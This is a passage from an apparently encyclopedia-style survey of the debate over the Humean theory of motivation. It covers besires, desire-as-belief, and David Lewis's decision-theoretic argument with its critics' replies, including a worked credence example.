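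The two sides are also closer than the dispute about burdens suggests. If two teachers both believe that they ought to keep their promises, and only one stays in to keep a promise, rationalists have to explain the difference. May answers that some people have a disposition to form desires that match their judgments. He denies that this disposition is itself a desire, because it has no content and sets no goal. But on Smith's account, a desire to do what one ought is, roughly, a disposition to do whatever one believes one ought to do. If May's disposition counts as a desire, the dispute with Humeans like Smith nearly disappears.

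There may be a way to tell a standing desire to do as one ought from a bare disposition to act on one's judgments. Someone with the desire would be likely to check whether she has forgotten any promises, and to avoid making ones she might break. The disposition would have no effect until she made a judgment. Conscientious people do check, but this supports the Humean only weakly, since a rationalist can say that they check because they judge that they ought to.

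### Sinhababu's defence of the stronger theory

Sinhababu defends both the thesis that action requires desire and the desire-out, desire-in principle. He presents them as claims about human beings, not as truths about what "desire" or "action" means, and he thinks there could be creatures whose beliefs alone produced new motivation. He also argues that desires do more than move us. They cause pleasure and displeasure, direct attention, and grow stronger when the person sees or vividly imagines what she wants. He therefore doesn't define desires as whatever moves us, and it would count against his theory if people's actions came without these other effects.

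He also divides desires into positive desires and aversions. A positive desire for something brings delight when it seems likely and disappointment when it doesn't. An aversion to something brings anxiety when it seems likely and relief when it doesn't. People often use "want" only for positive desires, so the teacher may truthfully say that she doesn't want to mark the papers and still have an aversion to breaking her promise.

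Sinhababu considers two ways the evening might go. In one, the teacher is seriously tempted by the party. The thought of going excites her, and missing it seems dreary. She expects only mild satisfaction from handing back the papers, but she dreads facing her students without them. We would expect these feelings if she had a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to letting the students down.

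In the other, she never considers breaking her promise, and the marking simply seems necessary to her. Her desire to go to the party is then the more intense feeling, but she still does the marking. Sinhababu thinks this is because she has little to picture. Obligation is an abstract idea, and she doesn't imagine failing because she knows that she is reliable. He compares this with an offer of $100 to jump from a fourth-floor window. Most people would refuse without picturing the fall, moved by a calm desire to stay alive. If the offer were $100 million for a medical charity, they might have to think about it, and their aversion would become violent. The teacher's aversion should similarly grow stronger if she pictures her students' disappointed faces. This prediction partly answers the complaint that the only evidence for calm passions is the actions they are meant to explain.

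The explanation answers the charge of triviality well, because it predicts what else we will find if the teacher has a desire. It is much weaker as evidence for the second thesis. Her dread shows that she has an aversion this evening, but not that she had it before she judged that she ought to keep her promise. A rationalist can say that the judgment produced both the aversion and the dread.

Sinhababu looks for evidence of an earlier desire in an example of Darwall's. Roberta, who has had a sheltered upbringing, sees a film about textile workers with lung disease and low wages. She is shocked and decides to hand out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her awareness of the workers' suffering could have moved her without any earlier desire. He argues that if she had already wanted to relieve suffering, she would have thought about how to do it before she saw the film. Sinhababu replies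 that he strongly wants his mother to be safe but rarely thinks about it, because nothing suggests that she is in danger. He takes Roberta's shock as a sign that she already cared whether people suffered. He adds that a man with a sadistic streak could watch the same film, picture the workers' lives just as vividly, and side with their employers.

The shock is better evidence than the teacher's dread, because people are not usually shocked by things they were indifferent to. But Roberta might have come to believe during the film that the workers were being wronged, and that belief might have caused both her shock and her desire to help. The sadist shows that imagination alone doesn't determine what people want, but he may not share Roberta's belief.

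May changes the example so that Roberta's belief that she ought to help plays a part in causing her to act, and asks why there must also have been an earlier desire. That is a fair question for someone who thinks the rationalist's story is impossible, but Sinhababu thinks only that the story isn't true of human beings, which an imaginary example can't refute.

### How much does simplicity prove?

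Sinhababu admits that a rationalist can explain the teacher's and Roberta's feelings as well as he can, so his case for the second thesis depends on simplicity. Both sides must appeal to desires to explain what people do when they are hungry or thirsty, and to aversions to explain why someone surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. Humeans use only these states to explain the teacher, whereas rationalists add a way for beliefs to produce motivation, and there are no uncontroversial examples of beliefs doing so in that way.

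May replies that the addition is small. Rationalists like him don't believe in a new kind of mental state, and Humeans already accept that a belief can lead to a new desire when an older desire is present. He also doubts that simplicity is a good guide to the mind. For example, psychologists used to speak of memory in general, but now they distinguish short-term from long-term memory, and memory for facts from memory for skills.

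Leffler (2022), in *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?*, argues that the Humean theory may not be the simpler one. He says the relevant kind of simplicity is having few kinds of thing in a theory, rather than few instances of each. The Humean theory explains action with two kinds of state, beliefs and desires, while a theory on which beliefs alone cause actions needs only one. Humean desires are also not simple in themselves, given everything that Sinhababu takes them to do.

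Sinhababu answers that we should look for the simplest psychology overall, not the simplest explanation of each thing. Otherwise we could explain anything by inventing a force just for it. Leffler objects that Sinhababu doesn't offer a whole psychology, since he leaves out things like depression and self-deception, and that his selection of action, thought and feeling is arbitrary. This seems unfair. A theory of action that uses only beliefs still has to explain what moves a thirsty person to drink. If the explanation is a special sort of belief that behaves like thirst, the theory still includes the second kind of state but calls it a belief.

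Leffler has a better point about which Humean theory we are comparing. In later work, Smith adds a capacity for instrumental rationality to belief and desire, partly to rule out cases where a desire causes a movement by accident. If Humeans need this capacity, they already accept that something other than a desire helps to turn beliefs and desires into action. A rationalist can then propose that the same capacity, or a slightly broader one, takes the teacher from believing that she ought to mark the papers to wanting to. The Humean theory would still be simpler, but only because it gives a smaller role to a capacity that both sides accept. That is a weak reason to think that the teacher wanted to keep her promises before she believed that she ought to.

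## Can one state both describe the world and move the agent?

A rationalist can say that the teacher's belief about her promise produced a desire to mark the papers or, more boldly, that the belief moved her by itself, with no separate desire. The belief would then be a "besire", a word J. E. J. Altham coined in 1986 for a single state that represents the world as a belief does and motivates as a desire does (Edwards 2011, *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*). Smith's argument supports the Humean theory only if he can rule out such states.

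### What a kind person sees

Philosophers usually associate besires with John McDowell, who wrote before Altham coined the word, and with Margaret Little. According to McDowell, a kind person is sensitive to what other people's feelings require of her. Suppose a shy boy is standing alone on his first day at a new school. A kind pupil sees his shyness as a reason to go over and talk to him, and for McDowell, her seeing it this way is enough to explain why she goes, without adding that she wants to be kind. A pupil who doesn't go may know that the boy is shy, but he doesn't see the situation as she does. Little later defended this view of virtue as a kind of knowledge against Humean objections.

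Smith answers that Humeans can equally explain why the kind pupil acts, because being virtuous includes having desires that reliably lead her to act on what she notices. The two sides therefore disagree about the pupil who stays where he is. McDowell thinks this pupil sees less than the kind one does, while Smith can say that he sees the same thing but cares less about it.

Simon Blackburn objects that if people had besires, we couldn't criticise them properly. In his example, which Edwards discusses, some schoolboys tease a newcomer. We want to say that they saw how shy and sensitive he was and responded badly. If seeing and responding are one state, Blackburn argues, we can say only that the boys lacked the state that kinder boys have. Edwards replies that we might still distinguish a besire's belief-like side from its desire-like side, as a coach can criticise a football team's defence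 without criticising its offence. But the more easily we can assess the two sides separately, the more a besire looks like a belief and a desire. A better reply would be that the boys had the ordinary belief that the newcomer was shy but failed to see his shyness as a reason to be gentle, and that we can blame them for that failure.

### Vanishing and persisting at once

Smith's main objection is that besires are "just plain incoherent". On his definition, a state with both directions of fit would have to both disappear and endure in response to the same perception, which is impossible.

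Bromwich agrees that a state with both directions of fit towards the same content would be incoherent, but she points out that a besire could have a different content for each direction. For example, a woman who believes that cruelty is wrong would give up this belief if she found a decisive reason to think that cruelty isn't wrong. Until then, the belief disposes her to prevent cruelty, not to make cruelty wrong. When she sees a man kicking a dog, she sees cruelty to prevent but nothing to suggest that cruelty is acceptable. So she keeps her belief and steps in, just as the teacher can keep hers while looking at unmarked papers. Holton makes the same reply using the belief that racism is wrong, and Law credits Little with a version on which one state has two contents, each with its own direction of fit.

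This reply defeats the charge of incoherence. Smith cannot easily object, as another Humean might, that a state with two contents is really two states, because he thinks that what a desire is for depends on what it disposes the person to do. By that standard, the woman has a desire to prevent cruelty, but it doesn't follow that this desire is a different state from her belief.

Other attempts to meet the charge are less successful. Law argues that even a single content can have both directions. This works if the directions are norms of different kinds, but Smith's directions are tendencies. Edwards compares a besire to a football team, which tends both to score points and to prevent them. But the team tries to score its own points and prevent the other side's, so its two tendencies are also directed at different things.

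Archer claims that his definition rules out states with both directions of fit, whatever their contents. By his test, states with the direction of fit of belief can supply premises for ordinary valid inferences, and states with the direction of fit of desire cannot. The belief that cruelty is wrong can supply such premises, so by this test it has only the direction of fit of belief.

This is true because of how Archer defines the two directions, but we can't infer from it what beliefs can cause. The woman can use her belief as a premise, and Archer's test doesn't rule out that the same belief also makes her step in when she sees the man kicking the dog. If it does, she has a goal without being in a state that has desire's direction of fit, as Archer defines it. Smith's second premise, that having a goal is being in a state the world must fit, would then be false. A Humean who uses Archer's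 definition to exclude besires therefore still has to show that a belief can't give someone a goal.

### Do all beliefs motivate?

If only moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, we need to know why moral content gives them that ability. Bromwich avoids this problem by arguing that all beliefs can motivate.

She starts with the widely accepted idea that believing something involves being disposed to act, think, feel and expect as if it were true. Suppose we are told that Margot believes flatback turtles, a species of marine turtle, are endangered. But when a colleague asks whether she knew this, she shakes her head and says she had no idea that any marine turtles were at risk, and she has no wish to mislead him. When she reads an article about flatbacks, she has no expectations about whether it will say they are endangered. It is hard to see in what sense she believes that they are.

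Humeans can accept all this, because acting as if something is true is different from being moved to bring something about. In another of Bromwich's examples, Mary believes that there is a fire in the kitchen. She might call the fire brigade, smother the flames with a damp tea towel, or jump up and down screaming. If she had started the fire to collect the insurance, she would act as if there were a fire by leaving quietly and closing the door behind her. Each response makes sense given a fire and whatever Mary is trying to achieve. We can't tell what she is trying to achieve from her belief about the fire, and Bromwich accepts that it takes further beliefs or desires to determine what she does.

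The same is true of moral beliefs. Bromwich says the belief that adultery is wrong disposes people to be faithful. But a man who believed this and didn't care about doing wrong might act as if it were true by taking more trouble to hide his affair. A disposition to act as if adultery is wrong is therefore not enough to dispose him to be faithful, and the dispute is about whether his belief could supply whatever else he needs.

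Bromwich does think that every belief can motivate one particular action. According to her "minimal thesis", someone who believes that *p* will say yes when asked whether *p*, other things being equal. David believes that the knives and forks are on the table, so he says yes when Carole asks him whether they are. A desire to give her the silent treatment could stop him from answering, but it doesn't follow that he needs a desire to be honest when he does answer. The Humean says that he does need some such desire, and Bromwich concedes that so far the two explanations are tied.

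To decide between the two theories, Bromwich imagines that David hears the question and says nothing. On the Humean theory, he might simply have had no desire to answer. This would be strange, since we would expect him to have some motive for staying silent. Humeans could reply that everyone has a standing desire to cooperate in conversation, but Bromwich doubts that this is true of a three-year-old who says yes when asked whether she has jam on her hands.

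The child could want to please the person asking without having any idea of cooperation. She might also be answering automatically. In that case she may not be acting for a reason, and Smith's argument covers only people who are. Bromwich thinks answers like hers are intentional because the speaker could have done otherwise if she had wanted to. But a yawn isn't intentional just because the person could have stifled it if she had wanted to.

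Bromwich also appeals to experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people dull tasks, such as repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools. They then paid some participants one dollar and others twenty to tell the next participant that the tasks were interesting. Afterwards, the people who got one dollar rated the tasks more favourably than before, while those who got twenty still found them dull. People paid twenty dollars could tell themselves they had lied for the money, but one dollar was too little to explain the lie. Bromwich infers that if David acted against his belief about the cutlery without any incentive, he would probably stop believing it.

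She argues that Humeans have to explain these results by a desire for something else, such as a consistent or moral self-image, and that such theories fit the evidence less well than Festinger's original theory. But Festinger compared the drive to reduce dissonance to hunger and thirst, which are Humeans' favourite examples of desire. A Humean can say that people change their minds because they are averse to the conflict itself. The experiment shows that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done, but not that beliefs produce actions without desires.

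Even if the minimal thesis is true, it does little to explain moral motivation, which Bromwich herself describes as very different from the motivation to answer a question. Some moral judgments also don't seem to motivate, such as judgments about what other people ought to do, as Gregory argues in *Are all normative judgements desire-like?* Someone can judge that a stranger in another country ought to visit his sick friend without being inclined to do anything about it. A defender of besires would do better to claim only that some moral judgments are besires, especially judgments about what one ought to do oneself.

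### Can the judgment survive without the motivation?

Smith has a second argument, which he can use even if besires are coherent. If the judgment that an action is right were a besire, no one could make it without being motivated to act on it. Yet Smith considers it a fact of ordinary experience that people sometimes judge an action right without being motivated to do it. He relies on the philosopher Michael Stocker's descriptions of "depressions", which can take away someone's motivation without changing her values. A woman who has visited her sick friend every week may still judge that it would be right to go, but be too listless to feel any motivation.

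Nick Zangwill makes a similar argument about people who are not depressed. In Edwards's illustration, John sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti on Tuesday and judges that he ought to give money to Oxfam. He is strongly motivated, but his phone is dead. On Wednesday he remembers his judgment but feels only slightly motivated. Zangwill thinks the judgment has stayed the same while the motivation has changed, and that a separate desire best explains the change. In *The indifference argument* (2008), he also rejects the common reply that people who are indifferent to their moral judgments must be irrational.

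Bromwich replies that Smith merely asserts that depression leaves moral judgment intact. Depressed people may say they still judge an action to be right, but she cites studies in which they have irrational thoughts and take an unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future. This evidence doesn't show that they have lost their moral judgments, because a woman can think too badly of herself and still judge that she ought to visit her friend. Depressed people often reproach themselves for not doing what they think they should, which is hard to explain if they no longer think they should do it. Bromwich's reply also doesn't apply to John, who is not depressed.

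McDowell could say that the listless woman no longer sees her friend's illness as she used to, so her judgment has changed. But she still says that she ought to go, gives the same reasons as before, and feels guilty about staying at home. If the only sign that her judgment has changed is that it no longer moves her, no case of this kind could count against besires. Humeans face the same objection when they attribute an undetected desire to everyone who acts from duty. McDowell's claim would be more convincing if there were other signs of the change, for example if the woman no longer noticed how lonely her friend sounded on the phone. Without such signs, Smith's examples don't refute the besire theorist, but this reply gives people who don't already believe in besires no reason to do so.

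A besire theorist could say instead that only some people have besires, perhaps only the virtuous. In what he calls a "knockdown" argument, Smith replies that a virtuous person could surely become weak-willed and lose her motivation while keeping her moral knowledge. The besire theorist can accept this and say that the person has a besire when she is motivated and an ordinary belief with the same content when she isn't. Smith's argument then shows that people can have the belief without the motivation, but not that a motivated person has the belief and a separate desire. Similarly, ice can lose its hardness and still be water, but it isn't made of water and a separate ingredient that makes it hard.

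We would still want to know what distinguishes a good week from a bad one. With ice, it is the temperature. Humeans say that in a bad week the woman has lost a desire, or something is blocking it. The besire theorist could cite her mood or tiredness, neither of which is a desire. Since both sides can describe everything she does, Holton thinks Smith's only remaining argument is Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more kinds of thing than we need to explain the facts. This is a reason not to believe in besires until we find something only they can explain, but not to think they are impossible.

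Some besire theorists might accept a looser connection between judgment and motivation. Bromwich mentions the view that a belief can persist without some of its usual dispositions as long as it keeps enough of the others. She rejects it because she wants motivation to be built into moral belief. Edwards allows besires that motivate people only some of the time, and he uses them to answer Zangwill. This deals with John's case, but a besire that moves him on Tuesday and not on Wednesday is very hard to distinguish from a belief accompanied by a desire on Tuesday only.

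### Signals, hunger and hope

Some of the most plausible two-way states have nothing to do with morality. Millikan (1995) observes that the same list can direct someone's shopping or describe what is already in the bag. She calls the first use "directive" and the second "descriptive", and proposes that some representations are both at once. She names these "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. Her standard examples are simple animal signals. A hen's food call, for instance, represents that there is food here and directs her chicks to come.

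On Millikan's account, the call is a single state, rather than a description joined to an instruction. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a representation of a goal, so using the two separately requires some simple inference. The chicks can respond to the call without inferring anything. If Millikan is right, two-way states are ordinary and may well have come before beliefs and desires.

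The hen's call is good evidence that two-way states are possible, but much weaker evidence that a belief can move a person to act for a reason, because the chicks can't consider whether there is food and then decide what to do about it. It is also debatable whether signals like this direct anything. Ward (2026) argues that a directive representation must help to bring about an outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any particular behaviour, since such representations explain how a system achieves the same outcome when conditions vary. If a chick can only run straight towards the sound, and doesn't look for a way round a fence in its path, the call triggers a movement without setting a goal. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive representations much more sparingly. The same question arises about value estimates, the predictions of future reward that guide the choices of some learning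 systems.

Swartzer suggests that appetites such as hunger and thirst are besires. He hypothesizes that they are perceptual experiences of what the body needs, contrary to Hume's claim that thirst represents nothing. On this view, hunger represents a need for food and also moves people to eat. It can misrepresent that need, as when someone still feels hungry just after a large meal. Since everyone is familiar with hunger, it is hard to accuse Swartzer of inventing a mysterious state to save a theory.

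But a Humean can accept most of this, because a perceptual experience isn't a belief. A man who knows he has eaten enough may still feel hungry, just as a driver who knows the road is dry may still see puddles. Humeans already count hunger as a desire, and their view is little affected if it also carries information about the body. They deny that a belief can move someone to act as hunger does. They seem to be right in this case, since a patient who has lost her appetite may believe her doctor that she needs food and still have no inclination to eat.

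In *A State of Besire* (2021), Fileva argues that hope is a besire. Her example is a novelist who has sold twenty copies of a self-published book and hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, as a belief can be, whereas a mere desire for the prize would not be. Once the committee announces another winner, he will probably be unable to keep hoping. But hope is also like desire, because it aims at its own fulfilment and can survive evidence that would end a belief. When Brown's boss tells him he won't get a pay rise, he stops believing he will get one. Until he sees his next payslip, though, he may still hope she will change her mind.

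Fileva's example, hope, has only one content, so her argument differs from Bromwich's. She revises Smith's definition so that a state is belief-like if it tends to give way to evidence that not *p*, and desire-like if it tends to persist despite such evidence. Hope can then be both, because it gives way to conclusive evidence but persists when the evidence is strong but inconclusive. The revised definition is too broad, because most beliefs persist despite weak evidence and give way to strong evidence, so they would also be both belief-like and desire-like. The revision also omits Smith's requirement that a desire dispose the person to make *p* true. Someone waiting for a lottery result can hope to win when there is nothing left for her to do.

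Fileva also argues that hope is more than a belief together with a desire. Vera and Alex both have lottery tickets, and both want to win but believe they probably won't. Alex keeps thinking about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw. Vera doesn't let herself hope, because she thinks she would very likely be disappointed. A Humean might answer that Vera keeps her mind off the prize because she has a further desire, to avoid disappointment. But even if hope is a distinct state, on Fileva's own account hoping for something entails desiring it, so anyone whose hope moves her to act has the desire that the Humean theory requires.

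## Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

A rationalist can accept that only desires move people to act, and add that desires are a kind of belief. On this view, called desire-as-belief, to want something is to believe that it is good, or that there is reason for it. The teacher did want to mark the papers, as Smith's argument implies, but wanting to mark them was just believing that she had reason to. This view is bolder than the claim that some states are besires, because it applies to every desire. The idea has roots in Aristotle and the Stoics, and Gregory defends it in *Desire as Belief* (2021).

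### Desires as beliefs about reasons

According to *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, to desire to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. If a man has lost his scarf and believes this gives him a reason to buy another, he wants to buy one. The reason needn't be moral, since someone may want to read a novel because she thinks it will be fun. Reasons vary in strength, as desires do, and a weak desire is a belief that you have a weak reason. Because the belief must be about your own reasons, judgments about what strangers ought to do don't count as desires.

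Gregory's main evidence is that desires respond to what we learn about our reasons. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. We should expect this if wanting to go is believing that there is reason to go. But a Humean can explain it too, because thinking about the food may remind you that the trip would get you something you already want.

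Gregory considers the objection that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. He replies that memories and intentions also have a direction of fit, so the contrast is fundamentally between two roles rather than between belief and desire. One state can play both roles if it has a different content in each, as in Bromwich's reply to Smith. In the scarf example, the state's content is that the man has a reason to buy a scarf when it plays the role of a belief, and that he buys one when it plays the role of a desire. We call the state a "belief" when we are interested in how it responds to evidence and a "desire" when we are interested in its power to motivate, much as we might have two names for a penknife with several tools. But the reply doesn't show that a belief about reasons has any power to motivate.

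### Hunger, cigarettes and the dentist

Hunger seems to be a desire that isn't a belief about anything. Gregory replies that the word covers both a feeling in the abdomen and a desire to eat, which usually occur together but needn't. People often want dessert when they aren't hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry without wanting to eat. The feeling isn't a belief, but the desire could be the belief that one has a reason to eat, and we often take the feeling to be that reason. This is plausible for an adult deciding whether to have lunch, but less so for the person fasting, who would normally say that she wants to eat and is resisting.

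Weakness of will raises the opposite problem, because people seem to believe that they have reasons to do things they don't want to do. Sally, for example, knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking, but she carries on. Gregory says that she does want to give up, which is why she finds her situation frustrating, but that she lacks motivation. He says desire has the power to motivate people but doesn't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so.

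That seems right about Sally, but it makes desires less useful for explaining what people do. Humeans usually explain a choice by saying that one desire was stronger than another. If the strength of a desire is the strength of the reason a person believes she has, then Sally's desire to stop is stronger, yet she smokes anyway. We need something else to explain why she smokes, and Humeans will suspect that it is a desire in their sense.

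Gregory also discusses Tabatha, who knows that she has good reason to go to the dentist but insists that she doesn't want to. But when she telephones for an appointment, she may naturally say that she wants to see the dentist today. She just doesn't want the pain. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* gives a similar explanation of people who say they don't want to go to work. They may mean only that they don't enjoy it, and if pressed would admit that they want to go so that they can pay the rent. Humeans can explain Tabatha's case in the same way, so it doesn't favour either side.

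### Addicts and cats

Amy, a heroin addict, believes she has very little reason to take the drug, but she craves it. Gregory suggests she may have a weak desire that motivates her far more than it should, or she may be moved by "some more primitive compulsion or drive" rather than a desire. He thinks real addicts may be moved by a mixture of these and a desire to avoid withdrawal.

Gregory makes a similar suggestion about animals. A cat seems to want milk, but it is doubtful that a cat has beliefs about normative reasons. We could say that it does have them, with a minimal grasp of what a reason is, just as it has a minimal grasp of what milk is. Or we could say that it has only drives. Gregory allows that the first view may suit chimpanzees and the second salmon, with no definite answer for some animals in between.

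In *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, Baker (2014) makes a point about a related view that also raises a problem for the generous option. To credit an animal with a thought about value, we would need to see it treat some ends as worth pursuing and others as unworthy, which takes much more sophisticated behaviour than pursuing some things and avoiding others. If a cat's going to its bowl is enough to show that it believes it has a reason to go there, then saying that the cat has this belief adds nothing to saying that it pursues the food.

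The stingy option in effect concedes that desire-as-belief is true, at most, of some of the states that move us. Smith's hungry cat keeps looking for food when it finds its bowl empty, so its drive sets a goal, and the drive is a desire in the broad sense of the word. Amy's craving also sets a goal, since she may plan carefully to get the drug. But a rationalist needs only some of these states to be beliefs. If even one belief about reasons is also a desire, then belief and desire are not always distinct, and the Humean theory is false as Smith states it.

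### Credence and expected value

David Lewis tried to refute desire-as-belief with mathematics. In *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999), which first appeared in 1988, he imagines a university department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your affable old friend and Meane is the opposite, but Meane is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis argues that a cold desire to hire the best candidate still moved you. His opponent can answer that this cold desire is just your belief about what would be good, and Lewis's theorem is meant to block that answer.

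The argument uses evidential decision theory, which represents a rational person's state of mind by two functions. Her credence, C, gives every proposition a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident she is that it is true. C(S given A) is her credence in S on the assumption that A is true, which equals C(A and S) divided by C(A). Her expected value, V, gives every proposition a number that measures how much she would welcome it if it were true. *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999), from 1996, restates the Humean picture in these terms, as the view that our actions "serve our values according to our credences".

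The two functions are connected because V(A) is the average of the values of the different ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is given A. Suppose a woman is wondering whether she will visit her sick friend tomorrow. A visit has a value of 0.8 for her if he is awake and 0.2 if he is asleep, and she thinks there is a three-quarters chance that he will be awake if she goes. The value of a visit is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

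Lewis formulates desire-as-belief as an equation. For every proposition A, there is some proposition, which we can read as "A is good", such that

V(A) = C(A is good)

however the person's credences change. So a rational person wants something exactly as much as she is confident that it is good. The equation needs a scale on which values, like credences, run from 0 to 1. It also treats goodness as all or nothing.

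### The worked example

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, and Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, both set out the simpler proof from 1996. Slightly reworded, it begins like this:

1. V(A) depends only on the values of the various ways for A to be true and on how likely they are given A. Learning that A is true changes neither, so it leaves V(A) as it was.
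2. Once she has learned A, her credence that A is good is what used to be C(A is good given A). The equation still holds, so V(A) = C(A is good given A).
3. Before she learned A, the equation told us that V(A) = C(A is good).
4. Therefore C(A is good given A) = C(A is good).

In other words, a rational person must always treat whether A is true as irrelevant to whether A is good. She can do this at one time, but she can't keep doing it as she learns more. Let A be the proposition that the woman visits her friend, and suppose she starts by thinking that the four combinations of A being true or false and good or not good are equally likely. She then learns from someone reliable that either she will visit him or a visit would be good, or both. This rules out the case in which A is neither true nor good, and she divides her credence equally among the other three.

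| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She visits, and a visit is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She visits, and a visit is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't visit, but a visit would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't visit, and a visit would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, her credence that a visit is good is 1/2, both overall and given that she visits. After she gets the information, her overall credence rises to 2/3, because a visit is good in two of the three remaining cases. Her credence given that she visits is still 1/2, because the information didn't rule out either of the two cases in which she visits. So what she learned has made her credence that a visit is good depend on whether she visits, and the equation can no longer hold.

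We can also see the problem without the intermediate steps. V(A) is an average over the cases in which she visits, and their relative likelihood hasn't changed, so V(A) is still 1/2. Her credence that a visit would be good has risen to 2/3, but she doesn't want to visit any more than she did before.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- She gives some credence to each of the four cases.
- She updates by conditionalization, which means that her new credence in anything is her old credence in it given what she has learned.
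- A rational person could learn just that A is true, or just that "A or A is good" is true.
- The value of each completely specific way the world might be stays the same, so V(A) doesn't change when she learns A.
- "A is good" stands for the same proposition before and after, and the equation holds both times.

The four cases don't have to be equally likely. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that weakening the equation so that desire only roughly matches credence, or is proportional to it, doesn't help either, because the gap can be large.

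### Does the result depend on the decision theory?

Williams doubts that a rational person could learn just any proposition by itself. Even if we always learn by conditionalization, we may not be able to get purely factual information without changing any of our views about what is good. The doubt is reasonable for some propositions, but it is hard to see what would stop the woman from hearing that at least one of two things is true.

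*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) rejects the assumption that V(A) stays the same when someone learns A. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using, V(A) is usually interpreted as measuring how welcome the news that A would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will. As you become certain of a proposition, its value approaches that of a trivial truth, which is not news.

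Lewis defended the assumption in a passage that Bradley and Stefánsson quote. He argued that a completely specific possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, and that we value the possibility by that hypothesis, not by our own opinions. He would therefore give a high value to a hypothetical case in which pain is the only good and we are all about to be in agony. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this defence requires propositions about their own goodness, which desire-as-belief doesn't need.

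They seem to be right about news value, but the equation still fails. If anything the woman learns becomes neutral for her, and her desire for it must equal her credence that it is good, then learning it must move that credence to the same neutral number, whatever it is. But nobody should become less sure that a visit is good just because she finds out that she will make it.

Bradley and Stefánsson have a simpler objection, which is that the equation conflates how sure we are that something is good with how good we think it is. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard while you are sailing. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob, but saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. According to the equation, your credence that saving both would be good should then be nearly 2, which is impossible. With six friends in the water,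 your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than 1/6.

Gregory's version avoids this mistake because it ties the strength of a desire to the strength of the reason, and someone can be certain that she has a weak reason. But allowing degrees doesn't by itself avoid Lewis's problem. Williams notes that Lewis extended the result in his 1988 paper to theories on which a person's desire matches how good she expects something to be.

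Another suggestion is that Lewis chose the wrong decision theory. Evidential decision theory favours an act if it is a sign of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to produce one, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. Lewis preferred the causal theory as a guide to choice but, as Hájek and Pettit explain, he thought the evidential theory was adequate for measuring desirability, since winning a million dollars is desirable even for someone who can't make it happen.

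Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, argue that opponents of Hume can avoid the proof by measuring desire with causal decision theory. That theory takes its weights from supposing that A were true rather than from learning that A is true. Learning A may therefore change the value of A, so the proof's first step fails. Williams revises the proof by replacing learning with supposing. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so the value of A stays the same under the supposition, and a similar contradiction follows for people who know the relevant chances or know exactly how outcomes depend on what they do. One formulation of causal decision theory still avoids the contradiction, but he thinks there are independent objections to it.

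### Price's conditional version

A better reply changes the equation and keeps the decision theory. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed that desire should match a conditional credence:

V(A) = C(A is good given A)

This is sensible, because someone deciding whether she wants to visit her friend needs to know how good a visit would be if she made it. It also gives the right numbers in the example, where V(A) and her credence that a visit is good, given that she makes it, are both 1/2 before and after she gets the new information.

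According to Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis argued that this equation amounts to a view he called desire by necessity, V(A) = C(G given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He didn't claim to refute the equation, but he described desire by necessity as "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". On this view all rational people desire the same ultimate good, whereas Lewis's opponent was supposed to hold only that what a person desires depends on what she believes.

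This view looks surprisingly Humean. Everyone has one basic desire, that something good should happen, and their other desires depend on their beliefs about what would make it more likely. This is close to the Humean explanation of the teacher, who already wants to do what she ought and then works out what that is. The only difference is that, on this view, rationality requires the basic desire. Campbell replies that Price need not accept a single G for everyone, because different people could use different standards of goodness. But if two rational people can agree about all the facts and still have different standards, a Humean will say that their standards are just their basic desires.

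Campbell also argues that Lewis's own equation, correctly understood, implies a conditional equation, and that the table therefore misrepresents "A is good" as an ordinary proposition with its own credence. He admits that Lewis could respond by citing Lewis's earlier work on conditionals, which seems to show that no proposition could always have the credence that the conditional equation would require.

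In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) holds that a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness, and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. The view is consistent with decision theory and gives a sensible answer about Ann and Bob. But some doubt remains about versions with a fixed standard of goodness. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) proves that desire by necessity and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

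### Does "good" change its meaning?

Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's equation but deny that "A is good" always expresses the same proposition. What "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, and what "good" means might similarly depend on the speaker's state of mind. On one such view, calling a visit good means saying that you approve of it. When the woman learns something new, her attitudes may change, and "a visit is good" may then express a different proposition, to which she gives a credence of 1/2 instead of 2/3. The proof fails because it keeps using the old proposition.

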